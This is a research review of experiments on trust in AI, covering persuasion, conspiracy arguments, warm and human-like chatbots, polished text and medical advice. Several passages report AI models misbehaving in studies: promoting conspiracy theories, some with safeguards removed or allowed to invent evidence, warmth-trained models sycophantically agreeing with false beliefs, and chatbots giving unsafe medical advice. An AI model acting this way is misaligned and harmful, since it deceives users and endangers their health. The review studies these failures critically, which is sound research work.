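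The short replies in *Just the Facts* also suggest that effectiveness depends on more than the number of claims. They contained about a third fewer claims than the ordinary replies, 17.7 per conversation instead of 26.2. At 0.3 points per claim, they should have been about 2.6 points less effective, but they were 2.7 points more effective, with a 95% interval from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more.

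It probably matters more whether the facts address the person's actual reasons for a belief. Conversation can help, because someone who isn't convinced by an argument can say why, and the AI can respond. But if people explain their reasons in advance, as they did before receiving the single message about their conspiracy theory, the AI can address many of them without a conversation. This would explain why the message did nearly as well.

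Giving a model information about the person, by contrast, adds little to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues tried telling the model what people already thought about the issue and why, or training it on data that also included details such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point. Argyle and colleagues likewise found that a message tailored to a person's traits and beliefs was not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

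In the British experiments, even a model with no background information could read the person's replies and adapt to them. Personalisation was added to a conversation that was already somewhat personal, so these results don't mean that responding to what someone says is useless.

People who trust AI more change their beliefs somewhat more after talking to it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand combined three experiments with 2,594 people, who had rated beforehand how much they generally trusted new AI technologies. Each extra point on this 7-point scale was associated with a 2.1-point larger effect on conspiracy beliefs. But the beliefs of people whose trust was one standard deviation below average still shifted by 10.7 points. The researchers also cite an experiment in which the conversations worked about as well when people believed they were talking to a human expert. Favourable beliefs about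 machines are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the effect.

### When the facts are false

The British political experiments suggest that people often can't tell which of an AI's claims are wrong, so an AI that argues for something false may not be at a disadvantage, even if facts are what persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims, mostly with the help of a language model that could search the web, and judged 81% of them accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate.

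The instruction to use many facts made the most persuasive models less accurate. In the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others. The researchers also estimated that an AI combining the most effective model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

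The false claims seem more likely to be a by-product of packing in as many claims as possible than the reason the models were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but did not persuade people any better. This is still a bad result for trust, because people with calibrated trust would be more cautious with an AI that makes more errors, and here the conversations with more errors were often the most persuasive.

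Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) compared true and false cases more directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. The paper is a revised version of the conspiracy research mentioned in the previous section, with a fourth experiment and 3,996 participants in total. The first experiment involved 1,092 people and a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for a conspiracy theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against one.

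True answers did have an advantage in the reasoning experiments by Jones and colleagues, at least among confident people. The difference may be due to what people can check for themselves. During a chat, someone can work out whether a jar that fills on day 10 was half full on day 5, but would find it much harder to check whether a leaked document about the government exists.

People's general trust in AI also rose more after the AI had argued for the conspiracy theory (by 0.52 points on a 7-point scale) than after it had argued against it (by 0.37 points, p = 0.028). They rated the misleading arguments as stronger and said they had learned more new information from them. The researchers suggest that people liked hearing support for a theory they already found partly credible. The difference in trust is small, though, and the paper reports the opposite pattern for all four experiments combined,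 which conflicts with its own conclusions.

The true side had some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. False beliefs were also easy to correct. When a second AI conversation refuted the false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its original level.

Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments made a much larger difference. It reduced the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory to 4.6 points, while arguing against one still lowered belief by 11.0 points. One reason is that the model declined to promote the theory in about 15% of conversations and often argued against it instead. When it promoted the theory, it was less persuasive than without the instruction, but it still had some success because it could select true facts that gave a false impression.

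In the fourth experiment, the researchers allowed four newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 persuaded people both towards and away from the conspiracy theory. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against it even when instructed to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. Whether these conversations favoured the truth therefore depended largely on which claims the model would make, and less on whether people could recognise false ones.

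All the participants had a conversation rather than reading a written case for a conspiracy theory, so the experiments can't show whether the same false claims are more convincing in dialogue than in writing.

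## Warm, human-like, personalised and polished wording

Liao and Sundar's chatty health assistant differed from the plain one in several ways at once. Other researchers have varied style more selectively, by making an AI seem more human, making its answers warmer, having AI rewrite a text many times or tailoring an explanation to the reader.

### Human-like and machine-like cues

Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, ran two experiments in Germany, one with an article and one with a chatbot. In the article experiment, 862 people read a news story about a study in which a chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. Some versions described the chatbot in machine-like terms, such as precision and objectivity, some in human-like terms, such as empathy and warmth, and some in neither. Each version also emphasised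 either the progress AI brings or its risks.

When the story was about risks, machine-like wording raised trust in the AI by 0.48 points on a 7-point scale. Human-like wording raised it by 0.28 points, which is not significant after correcting for testing several outcomes. When the story was about progress, machine-like wording made no difference, and trust was about 0.12 points lower with human-like wording. The effects of a progress story and machine-like wording don't add up, although the abstract gives the impression that they do. Compared with a risk story that used neither kind of wording, a progress story raised trust by 0.43 points with or without machine-like wording. Readers may need reassurance that a machine is precise only after reading about what could go wrong.

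In the chatbot experiment, 868 people asked about brain–computer interfaces. Some talked to Kai, which had a human avatar and a warm manner, and others to InfoBot, which had a picture of a chip and kept to concise facts. People felt a stronger personal connection with Kai, by 0.54 points, but they didn't trust it more. Among those who had just read an article about the risks of AI, trust was 0.15 points lower for Kai (p = 0.19), with a 95% interval from 0.37 points lower to 0.07 points higher, so a substantial gain in trust is unlikely. They rated Kai's information 0.07 points more credible (p = 0.589). The results were similar after an article about progress.

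Kai did have more social presence, which went along with more trust. The estimated gain through social presence was 0.26 points. Since overall trust didn't rise, something else about Kai must have lowered it by at least as much. Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that people can feel connected to a chatbot and still be cautious about whether it is useful or safe.

They also conclude that people judge AI as a machine when they read and as a partner when they chat. The evidence for this is weaker, because the two experiments differed in much more than format. The readers learned about a chatbot they never used, the topics were different, and the chatbot experiment had no neutral version. Many participants also answered carelessly, which tends to hide small effects. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who gave the same answer throughout more than one set of questions, but they relaxed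 this rule before analysing the data because it would have removed about three-quarters of the participants.

A larger experiment also found no general gain in trust. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chatted with GPT-4o in their own languages. The most human-like version had a first name, varied its reply speed, wrote informally, showed empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions. People found it more human-like than the most machine-like version, but no more intelligent or competent.

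The researchers measured trust with survey questions and a game played for money. Human-like design did not raise trust everywhere, and they report that a design that builds trust in one country may reduce it in another. These differences between countries need confirmation, because comparing three human-like versions with the machine-like one in six countries gives 18 comparisons for each outcome, about one of which would be significant by chance.

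In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed what people believed about AI without changing its answers. The 470 American participants watched either no video or a five-minute video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. People who saw the companion video credited the models with more mental abilities, including emotional ones, which they rated at 2.15 out of 7, compared with 1.62 in the other groups. But they trusted the models' output less (4.31 out of 7) than people who saw the tool video (4.77). Trust in the other two groups fell in between, so the companion video may not have lowered trust compared with no video.

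Liao and Sundar suggest that people trust an assistant more when it seems less mechanical. The companion video made language models seem less mechanical, but trust did not rise. The comparison is imperfect because Chen and colleagues asked about language models in general, and even after the companion video most people thought the models had little emotional life.

In a second experiment, 604 people watched the same videos or none and then answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for example by saying that scuba diving at the sunken city of Port Royal is possible and then that it is completely banned. The videos made no significant difference to how often people chose Theta's answer, which was 77% of the time after the companion video, 76% with no video, 75% after the machine video and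 74% after the tool video.

The machine video made people more wary of answers that contradicted themselves. They followed these answers 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all groups. But half of the self-contradictory answers reached the right conclusion, so rejecting one did not always mean catching an error. Overall, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong (80%) than when it was right (71%).

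### Warm answers

Many people say a chatbot's personality matters to them. In *Personality over Precision*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2025) surveyed 173 Americans who used Google every day. Of these, 113 also used ChatGPT every day, and the other 60 used it less often. On a 5-point scale, the daily ChatGPT users rated ChatGPT as more trustworthy (4.30 against 3.47) and more human-like (3.97 against 3.03) than the others did. They were also more willing to agree that they would prefer ChatGPT because it is human-like, despite incorrect or misleading information (3.52 against 2.72).

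The survey can't show that human-likeness creates trust, because people who trust ChatGPT for other reasons may use it more and come to see it as human-like through familiarity. Respondents also face no consequences for saying they would put up with errors, and few people would knowingly accept a wrong drug dose because they enjoy talking to a chatbot.

The same researchers later tested warmth in an experiment, *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot that was right half the time. One question asked which single man-eating animal has caused the most deaths. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the Anopheles mosquito. To keep the content the same, the researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral chatbot's answers. Its versions began with "Amazing question!", used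 emojis and ended with an offer to explore the topic further.

Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer (odds ratio 2.1, p = 0.030). Someone with a 50% chance of agreeing with the neutral version would agree with the warm one about two-thirds of the time. The researchers conclude that warmth increases overreliance by making people agree with incorrect answers. But the odds of agreeing with right answers rose almost as much (odds ratio 1.9), though that increase narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). The result fits a similar rise in trust in right and wrong answers, as with Chat A in the invented example, much better than a specific failure to notice errors.

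Warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people got right, even when the chatbot was wrong. It could still have affected how often they agreed with the chatbot, because each question had four options and people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer often had two other wrong ones to choose from. The analysis adjusted for people's confidence and how difficult they thought the question was for the chatbot. People rated both after seeing the answer, so if warmth affected these ratings, the adjustment may have distorted the estimated effect of warmth on agreement.

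### Does warmth make the answers worse?

Outside such experiments, a warmer assistant may also give different answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five language models on real conversations in which an AI had rewritten the replies to sound warmer. The rewriting instructions, included in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), required the AI to keep all factual details unchanged while adding empathy, reassurance and a relaxed, friendly tone.

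The warm models nevertheless made more mistakes. Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase in the main analysis was 7.4 points, which is a better estimate for an ordinary question than the 10 to 30 points given in the abstract.

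The gap grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and to 11 points when they stated a false belief along with the question. In one example, a user who feels down says the Earth is flat. The original model politely disagrees, while the warm one offers sympathy and tells the user they are right.

To check whether any training would have had this effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations but with cold, direct replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge, so warmth training doesn't seem to have erased much knowledge. The researchers suspect that warm language often goes together with avoiding contradiction in human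 writing, and that the models learned both.

All five models date from 2024, and developers may have since found ways to make models warm without this loss. The experiment also measured only the models' answers, not whether users trusted them. But warmth could increase overreliance even if it had no effect on trust. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions and its users accept 70% of its wrong answers, whatever its tone. If warmth training raises its error rate from 20% to 27.4%, they will accept about 192 wrong answers instead of 140. Users would have to trust the warm version less for their trust to be calibrated.

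### Polished text

AI-written text usually reads smoothly, which could make it seem more credible because it is easier to process (processing fluency). In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) studied how a text changes when AI systems pass it along as in the game of telephone. Each system received the previous version and shared the important parts with the next. After 100 rounds, a final system wrote a version for human readers.

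About 200 people then read two short texts on artificial sweeteners and weight, one hedged and one assertive. They saw either the originals or the versions from the end of the chain. The table shows their average ratings on a 7-point scale.

| Rating | Hedged, original | Hedged, rewritten | Assertive, original | Assertive, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
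| Trust | 3.56 | 4.30 | 3.19 | 4.36 |
| Convincing | 3.28 | 4.32 | 3.62 | 4.15 |
| Level of confidence appropriate | 3.72 | 4.74 | 3.65 | 4.41 |
| Would use sweeteners | 2.93 | 2.53 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Credibility ratings rose by 0.64 points for the hedged text and 0.9 for the assertive one, but people's intention to use sweeteners did not increase.

It's doubtful that polish caused the increase. Ghafouri and Ferrara had written the originals to be unusually tentative or unusually certain, and the most extreme of their ten source texts used phrases such as "mathematical fact". Repeated rewriting brought all ten to a similar, moderate level of confidence. Readers may have preferred a text that neither hedged everything nor overclaimed, as their ratings of its confidence suggest. The experiment changed both how tentative the texts were and how smoothly they read, and the effects of these on trust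 are separate questions.

Readers also judged other rewritten texts worse than the originals. Rewriting cut a news article about library renovations from 195 words to about 50 and removed two-thirds of its details. People who read the shorter version answered 42% of factual questions correctly, compared with 81% for the original, and they noticed that it contained less information. Readers found a rewritten discussion of data privacy less fair to different viewpoints (4.85 versus 5.90) and a rewritten personal post less genuine (3.72 versus 5.25).

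Other evidence also gives little support to the idea that clear writing alone raises trust. Huschens and colleagues found that people considered ChatGPT's texts clearer than Wikipedia's but no more credible. A proper test would compare smooth and clumsy versions of both an accurate and a faulty answer, keeping each answer's facts and degree of certainty the same. None of these experiments did that. The best causal evidence for an effect of fluency still comes from the experiments on legibility and repetition, which used single-sentence statements unrelated to AI.

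### Answers tailored to the reader

An explanation that mentions a reader's job or hobbies might seem more accurate because it feels meant for them. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) cites earlier research in which personalised AI health advice increased people's trust, which in turn increased their intention to use such advice. But personalised advice often has different content, and it may deserve more trust if it takes someone's age or medication into account. To test whether personal wording makes an answer seem more accurate, an experiment has to personalise the wording while keeping the answer's correctness constant.

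Such experiments appear to be rare. *Personalized to Persuade* comes closest. It had 407 people in Britain read about Harborview, an invented city with a flooding problem, where experts recommended setting aside money for the risks of a new flood barrier. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts were exaggerating the risks. It used the same arguments with everyone, but it told some people that it would tailor its explanations to their background, and added analogies from their work or hobbies. The researchers also varied whether the assistant was warm or neutral.

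Participants rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. Tailoring alone reduced the assistant's effect on this confidence by 7.1 points, and warmth alone by 7.2, compared with a neutral, untailored assistant. When the assistant was both warm and tailored, its effect was 3.6 points smaller than the neutral, untailored one's, but this difference wasn't significant (p = 0.285). Participants also rated the neutral, untailored version most competent, at 5.09 out of 7 compared with 4.79 to 4.87 for the others, but those differences weren't significant.

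The researchers suggest that tailoring and praise may have looked like attempts to persuade. The tailored answers were also about 21 words longer, and an analogy from someone's hobby doesn't strengthen an argument about a flood barrier. Both tailoring and warmth made the answers easier to read, so here easier text went along with less persuasion. The negative effects of tailoring and warmth are uncertain, because they were smaller than the experiment could reliably detect and were no longer significant when the researchers controlled for length and readability.

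None of this changed what people decided. In each group, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the chat, so the assistant was influential even without personal touches. The experiment can't show how tailoring affects discernment, because it deliberately had no correct answer.

*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) used both true and false statements. People who received personalised replies from a chatbot moved their ratings towards the truth by 0.35 points, compared with 0.10 in the control group. But the control group had no chatbot, so generic replies might have worked just as well. For now, there is no good evidence that tailored wording makes a wrong answer seem more accurate.

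### Why the chatty assistant may have been different

Of the four features, warmth has the clearest causal evidence of increasing agreement with wrong answers, but that evidence comes from one small experiment, and warmth reduced persuasion in the Harborview experiment. AI rewriting raised credibility for one topic, for reasons that may have little to do with polish. Tailoring reliably made an assistant seem more personal, and human-like design reliably made it seem more human, but neither reliably increased trust. This is hard to reconcile with Liao and Sundar's finding that a chattier assistant was more credible.

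The plain versions may explain the difference, because ordinary chatbots already come across as warm. People rated the neutral assistants in *The Decision to Verify* and *Personalized to Persuade* at 4.78 and 4.49 out of 7 for warmth, both above the midpoint. In an earlier study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, with 1,100 people in ten countries, almost 68% found an ordinary GPT-4o chatbot at least somewhat human-like. When they explained what made it seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 22% mentioned the speed of its replies, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth.

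Emojis and compliments may therefore add little to a chatbot that already converses fluently. Liao and Sundar's scripted plain assistant may have seemed much stiffer than the neutral chatbots in these experiments, so a chatty manner could have made more difference there. If so, comparing a warm chatbot with a neutral one is also weak evidence of how a chatbot differs from a page, because even the neutral chatbot has most of what makes a conversation feel human.

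## Medical advice: what people trust, what they do and how good the answers are

The experiments described so far mostly used answers that researchers had selected or altered, so they can't show how often a real chatbot is right. In medicine, researchers have measured both how much people trust AI answers and how good those answers are. Trusting medical advice too much or too little can also be harmful. Someone having a heart attack may stay at home because a chatbot suggested indigestion, or may ignore correct advice to call an ambulance because it came from a machine.

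### Doctors' answers and AI answers without a label

*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) compared how the public rates medical answers from doctors and from AI. An earlier version, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), describes the full design. The researchers took 150 questions that people had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply, and had OpenAI's GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers classed 44% of the AI answers as low accuracy because most of the physicians chose "maybe" or "no".

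In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten question-and-answer pairs without knowing who had written the answers. All ratings in the table except the first are on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Rating | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Completeness and satisfaction | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
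| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Understood the answer | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

People trusted the high-accuracy AI answers significantly more than the doctors' answers, and the low-accuracy ones about as much as the doctors'. They were poor at distinguishing the two kinds of AI answer, trusting the high-accuracy ones only 0.20 points more. Even that difference may be due to chance, since the slightly larger difference in trust between the low-accuracy AI answers and the doctors' answers wasn't statistically significant.

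The title's claim that people overtrust AI is harder to establish. An answer counted as low accuracy even if one of the four physicians called it accurate and the other three called it "maybe" accurate. The physicians who sorted the answers also apparently knew that AI had written them, which seems to have lowered their ratings. Six other physicians who didn't know the source found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI answers and the doctors' answers (p = 0.226), but physicians who did know rated the AI answers as clearly less accurate. So some of the low-accuracy answers may have been no worse than what the doctors wrote, and people who trusted both equally may have been roughly correct.

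The doctors' answers also didn't set a high standard. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* notes that doctors usually volunteer their answers on such forums and may not be trying to give their best answer. One reply, about taping fingers to prevent injury, contains several typing errors. Participants understood the AI answers significantly better, although both kinds were about equally long, so clearer writing may explain some of the extra trust. Conversation can't explain it, because every participant read single answers and couldn't reply.

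### Answers that people know come from AI

In a separate experiment, Shekar and colleagues asked 98 people to guess whether a doctor or AI had written each answer. The participants were right about half the time, and about as confident when wrong as when right. But people who use a chatbot know they are reading AI answers, which lowers their trust.

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people short exchanges about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT had drafted the answers and a physician had corrected them. Everyone read the same text, but the researchers attributed it to a doctor, to AI or to a doctor working with AI. In the first of two experiments, people rated the advice as less reliable (by 0.28 standard deviations) and less empathetic (by 0.27) when it was attributed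 to AI rather than a doctor. Adding a doctor to the AI label didn't raise these ratings. In the second experiment, people were also less willing to follow advice they thought involved AI.

The AI label did not make people less curious about the tool. At the end of the second experiment, participants could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers, and 18.5% of the AI group did so, compared with 19.3% of the doctor group. People may be willing to try a medical chatbot even if they think less of its advice.

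Because all of this advice was accurate, the label only reduced trust in good answers. To help people tell good answers from bad, a label would have to reduce trust in bad answers more, but the little evidence available suggests the opposite. Shekar and colleagues showed another 100 people the same kinds of answers with labels. People trusted high-accuracy AI answers less when they were labelled as written by AI than when they were labelled as written by a doctor (p = 0.013), while the labels made no significant difference to trust in low-accuracy answers. With only about 33 people per label, this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

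These results seem to conflict, since people preferred AI answers in one experiment and marked them down in the others. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the writing from the effect of the label by varying both who wrote a health text and who it was attributed to. Their 142 participants trusted text from a language model more than text from health professionals. They also trusted any text more when it was labelled as a professional's, whoever had written it. So people tend to trust the way AI writes, but trust the text less when they are told that AI wrote it.

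Ratings of empathy show the same contrast. Richter, Buszello and colleagues combined four studies in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026) and found that people rated language models' replies as more empathetic than physicians' by about one standard deviation. Yet Reis and colleagues found that an AI label makes the same words seem less empathetic. Only two of the ten studies in Richter and colleagues' review measured trust, and none followed it over a longer period.

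### Advice that fits what people expect

In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) tested whether the source of health advice matters more than the advice itself. In this preregistered experiment, 1,502 American adults read conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice. The adviser was a human nurse, ChatGPT or an "AI nurse", described as a system specially trained on medical data. People rated the credibility of the advice from 1 to 5. In two of the scenarios, the nurse's advice averaged 3.53, ChatGPT's 3.21 and the AI nurse's 3.13, so describing the AI nurse as medically trained did not make its advice more credible than ChatGPT's.

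The researchers also varied whether the advice was what most people would expect. In one scenario, someone with chest discomfort was told either to seek emergency care or that a heart attack was unlikely and they should treat acid reflux. In another, someone trying to lower their cholesterol was told either to cut saturated fat, which is the usual advice, or to eat full-fat dairy and cut carbohydrates, which is less familiar. The researchers considered all the advice accurate, but people rated the unexpected advice less credible (3.12) than the expected advice (3.46). The gap was 0.20 points for cholesterol and 0.48 for chest discomfort, and it didn't differ significantly between the nurse and the two AI sources.

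People evidently judge medical advice by their own expectations, whoever gives it. That works when common sense is right, but otherwise it would make people doubt a correct answer and believe a familiar mistake. The experiment included no inaccurate advice, so it can't show how much familiarity would increase trust in a mistake.

People who agreed with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do" tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, though the correlation was weak (0.18) and there was none for ChatGPT. According to the abstract, they also saw the human nurse as less competent, but that correlation was only −0.08 and not significant. If the finding for the AI nurse holds up, a medical chatbot may be most convincing to the people who are least likely to check its advice with a doctor.

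### Using and following the advice

Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports on a survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026. About half (51%) used chatbots, according to Pew's published questionnaire results. Pew's chart of the reasons shows that 28% of all adults had used them to get health information quickly, 25% to find out what was causing symptoms and 22% to learn about treatments. Low cost was a reason for 22%.

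Pew Research Center found that nearly all people who used chatbots for health information found it at least somewhat helpful, and about half called it really helpful. But these users usually can't tell whether the information was correct. A wrong explanation for a headache may seem helpful until the headache gets worse. People who disliked the first answer may also have stopped using chatbots for health information. An earlier Pew report found that users were more likely to call chatbots convenient than accurate, so many may value them without fully believing them.

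Yun and Bickmore (2025) asked 297 people online what they did with the health information they found. Only 63 had used chatbots to find it, and 30 of them (48%) followed the advice, a smaller share than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. Allowing for chance, the true share could be from about 36% to 60%.

Yun and Bickmore interpret this as greater caution towards chatbots. But cautious people would be expected to check more, and only 12 of the chatbot users checked the information elsewhere, also a smaller share than for the other sources. Perhaps they asked chatbots more idle questions, whose answers they didn't need to act on or check. Participants' ratings of quality and trust also varied little between sources, so the difference in behaviour doesn't seem to come from a lower opinion of chatbots.

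In a February 2026 poll by KFF, a health policy organisation, about 8 in 10 American adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year and about 3 in 10 had sought it from AI, PBS reported. Some people use a chatbot to decide whether to see a doctor. An assistant principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week told PBS that she uses ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to decide whether to take time off for an appointment or keep an eye on the problem.

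### How good advice gets lost in a chat

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people make this sort of decision with a chatbot's help. They described symptoms of conditions ranging from a common cold to a brain haemorrhage, and asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine the symptoms were their own. Participants chose between five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each chatted with one language model from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and familiar websites such as the National Health Service's.

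When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best course of action in 56.3%. People who chatted with the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the best action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the best action about as often as the chatbot users but was clearly better at naming a relevant condition, with odds of success 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named a relevant condition, the equivalent figure for the control group would be about 47%.

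The researchers searched the chats to find out where the right answer had gone missing.

| Stage | Relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model reads the full description | 94.9% |
| Model chats with a participant | about 69% |
| Participant gives a final answer | under 34.5% |

About 26 points were lost before the model had suggested anything useful, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 chats that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message lacked information the model needed, and only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else.

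The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another chat, the model recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number, neither of which would help someone in Britain.

At least another 34 points were lost between the model's suggestions and the participant's final answer. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per chat, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Trusting the chatbot more, or trusting it less, would not have fixed this, because people needed to tell its good suggestions from its bad ones.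 One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The loss may be smaller than it appears in the table. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, which favours longer lists, and a model may list more conditions than a participant does. Participants also worked from a written description, whereas someone who is really ill knows which symptom hurts most. And newer models may be better at asking for missing details, as a doctor would.

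Still, people here did worse with a conversation than with ordinary web pages, for reasons that have little to do with too much trust. A web page about headaches lists the warning signs whether or not the reader thinks to ask about them, while a chatbot works mainly from what the person has typed. That makes its answer more personal, but also less reliable if the person forgot something or didn't want to mention it. Pew's respondents who used chatbots for health were split on whether they were comfortable sharing personal health information with them.

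Testing a model on simulated patients doesn't reveal this problem. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their success in a given scenario was unrelated to that of real people. Scores on medical exam questions were also a poor guide to how well real people did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

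### What newer medical AI gets right and wrong

Newer systems do well on much harder diagnoses than those in the Oxford experiment. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) could solve up to 85% of a set of *New England Journal of Medicine* cases chosen for their difficulty. The 21 doctors in the comparison solved 19.9%, but The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that they had no access to search engines, textbooks or colleagues. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that these are core resources in modern medicine.

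The doctors would presumably have solved more cases with those resources. They were also all generalists, who would normally refer many of the hardest cases to a specialist, so the size of MAI-DxO's lead is weak evidence of how it compares with ordinary medical practice.

MAI-DxO also asks questions and orders tests, so it doesn't depend on patients knowing which symptoms to mention. That could prevent much of the loss that Bean and colleagues found. But it was tested on written cases from a journal, and real patients can get bored, embarrassed or distracted. It is also a different system from the chatbots that people consult at home.

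In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured how often AI medical advice could harm patients. They adapted 100 questions that doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists about their patients, and had panels of physicians rate 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. The AI could make a harmful error by recommending an inappropriate action or leaving out an appropriate one. The researchers called an error severe only if all three physicians who rated the action agreed.

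The 2026 revision reports tests of 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error, and the clinical tools did best. In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted badly to an immunotherapy drug and wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and consulting her oncologist and an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised going ahead cautiously with medication to prevent another reaction. Both plans sound professional, and a patient could not easily tell which was safer.

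Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions. This matters for trust because most experiments on discernment contain false statements that a careful reader might notice, like the wolf advice in the experiments by Anderl and colleagues. If a medical answer leaves out an urgent blood test, everything in it may still be true, so getting better at telling true claims from false ones wouldn't help, nor would checking each claim against a reliable source.

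The harm figures probably overstate omissions, because the automatic grading often counted an action as missing if an answer only implied it. They also describe what could happen if a doctor followed the advice without further thought, and the cases are harder than most questions from the public. A closer comparison for chatbot users is an evaluation cited in *No-Harm-Jury*, a 2026 paper on a different test of medical answers. Physicians in that evaluation found 5% to 13% of chatbot replies to real patients' questions unsafe.

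These figures are compatible with Microsoft's, because a system can be very good at naming a rare disease and still fail to tell the patient when to come back. Someone who has read about the diagnoses may expect the rest of the advice to be equally good.

### How much trust is right?

The results for GPT-4o in the Oxford experiment show why no single level of trust is right. Given the full description, it named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time but chose the best course of action only 64.7% of the time. A user who assumed it was right 80% of the time about everything would trust it too little on what the illness might be and too much on whether to go to hospital. The right level also depends on what the user has typed. In the chats with participants, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition only 65.7% of the time, so the same user would trust it too much on both questions.

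People don't seem to adjust their trust to the type of health question. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, trust was about the same for general health information, questions about symptoms and questions about treatment. A typical answer includes no sign of where the assistant is weak.

Even someone who knew exactly how often a chatbot was right would need to consider how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Suppose missing an emergency is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary trip to hospital. If the chatbot says to stay at home and is right with probability *p*, staying at home has an expected harm of 50 × (1 − *p*), while going anyway has an expected harm of *p*. Staying is better only if *p* is above 50/51, or about 98%. If the chatbot instead says to go to hospital, the same calculation favours going if its chance of being right is more than about 2%.

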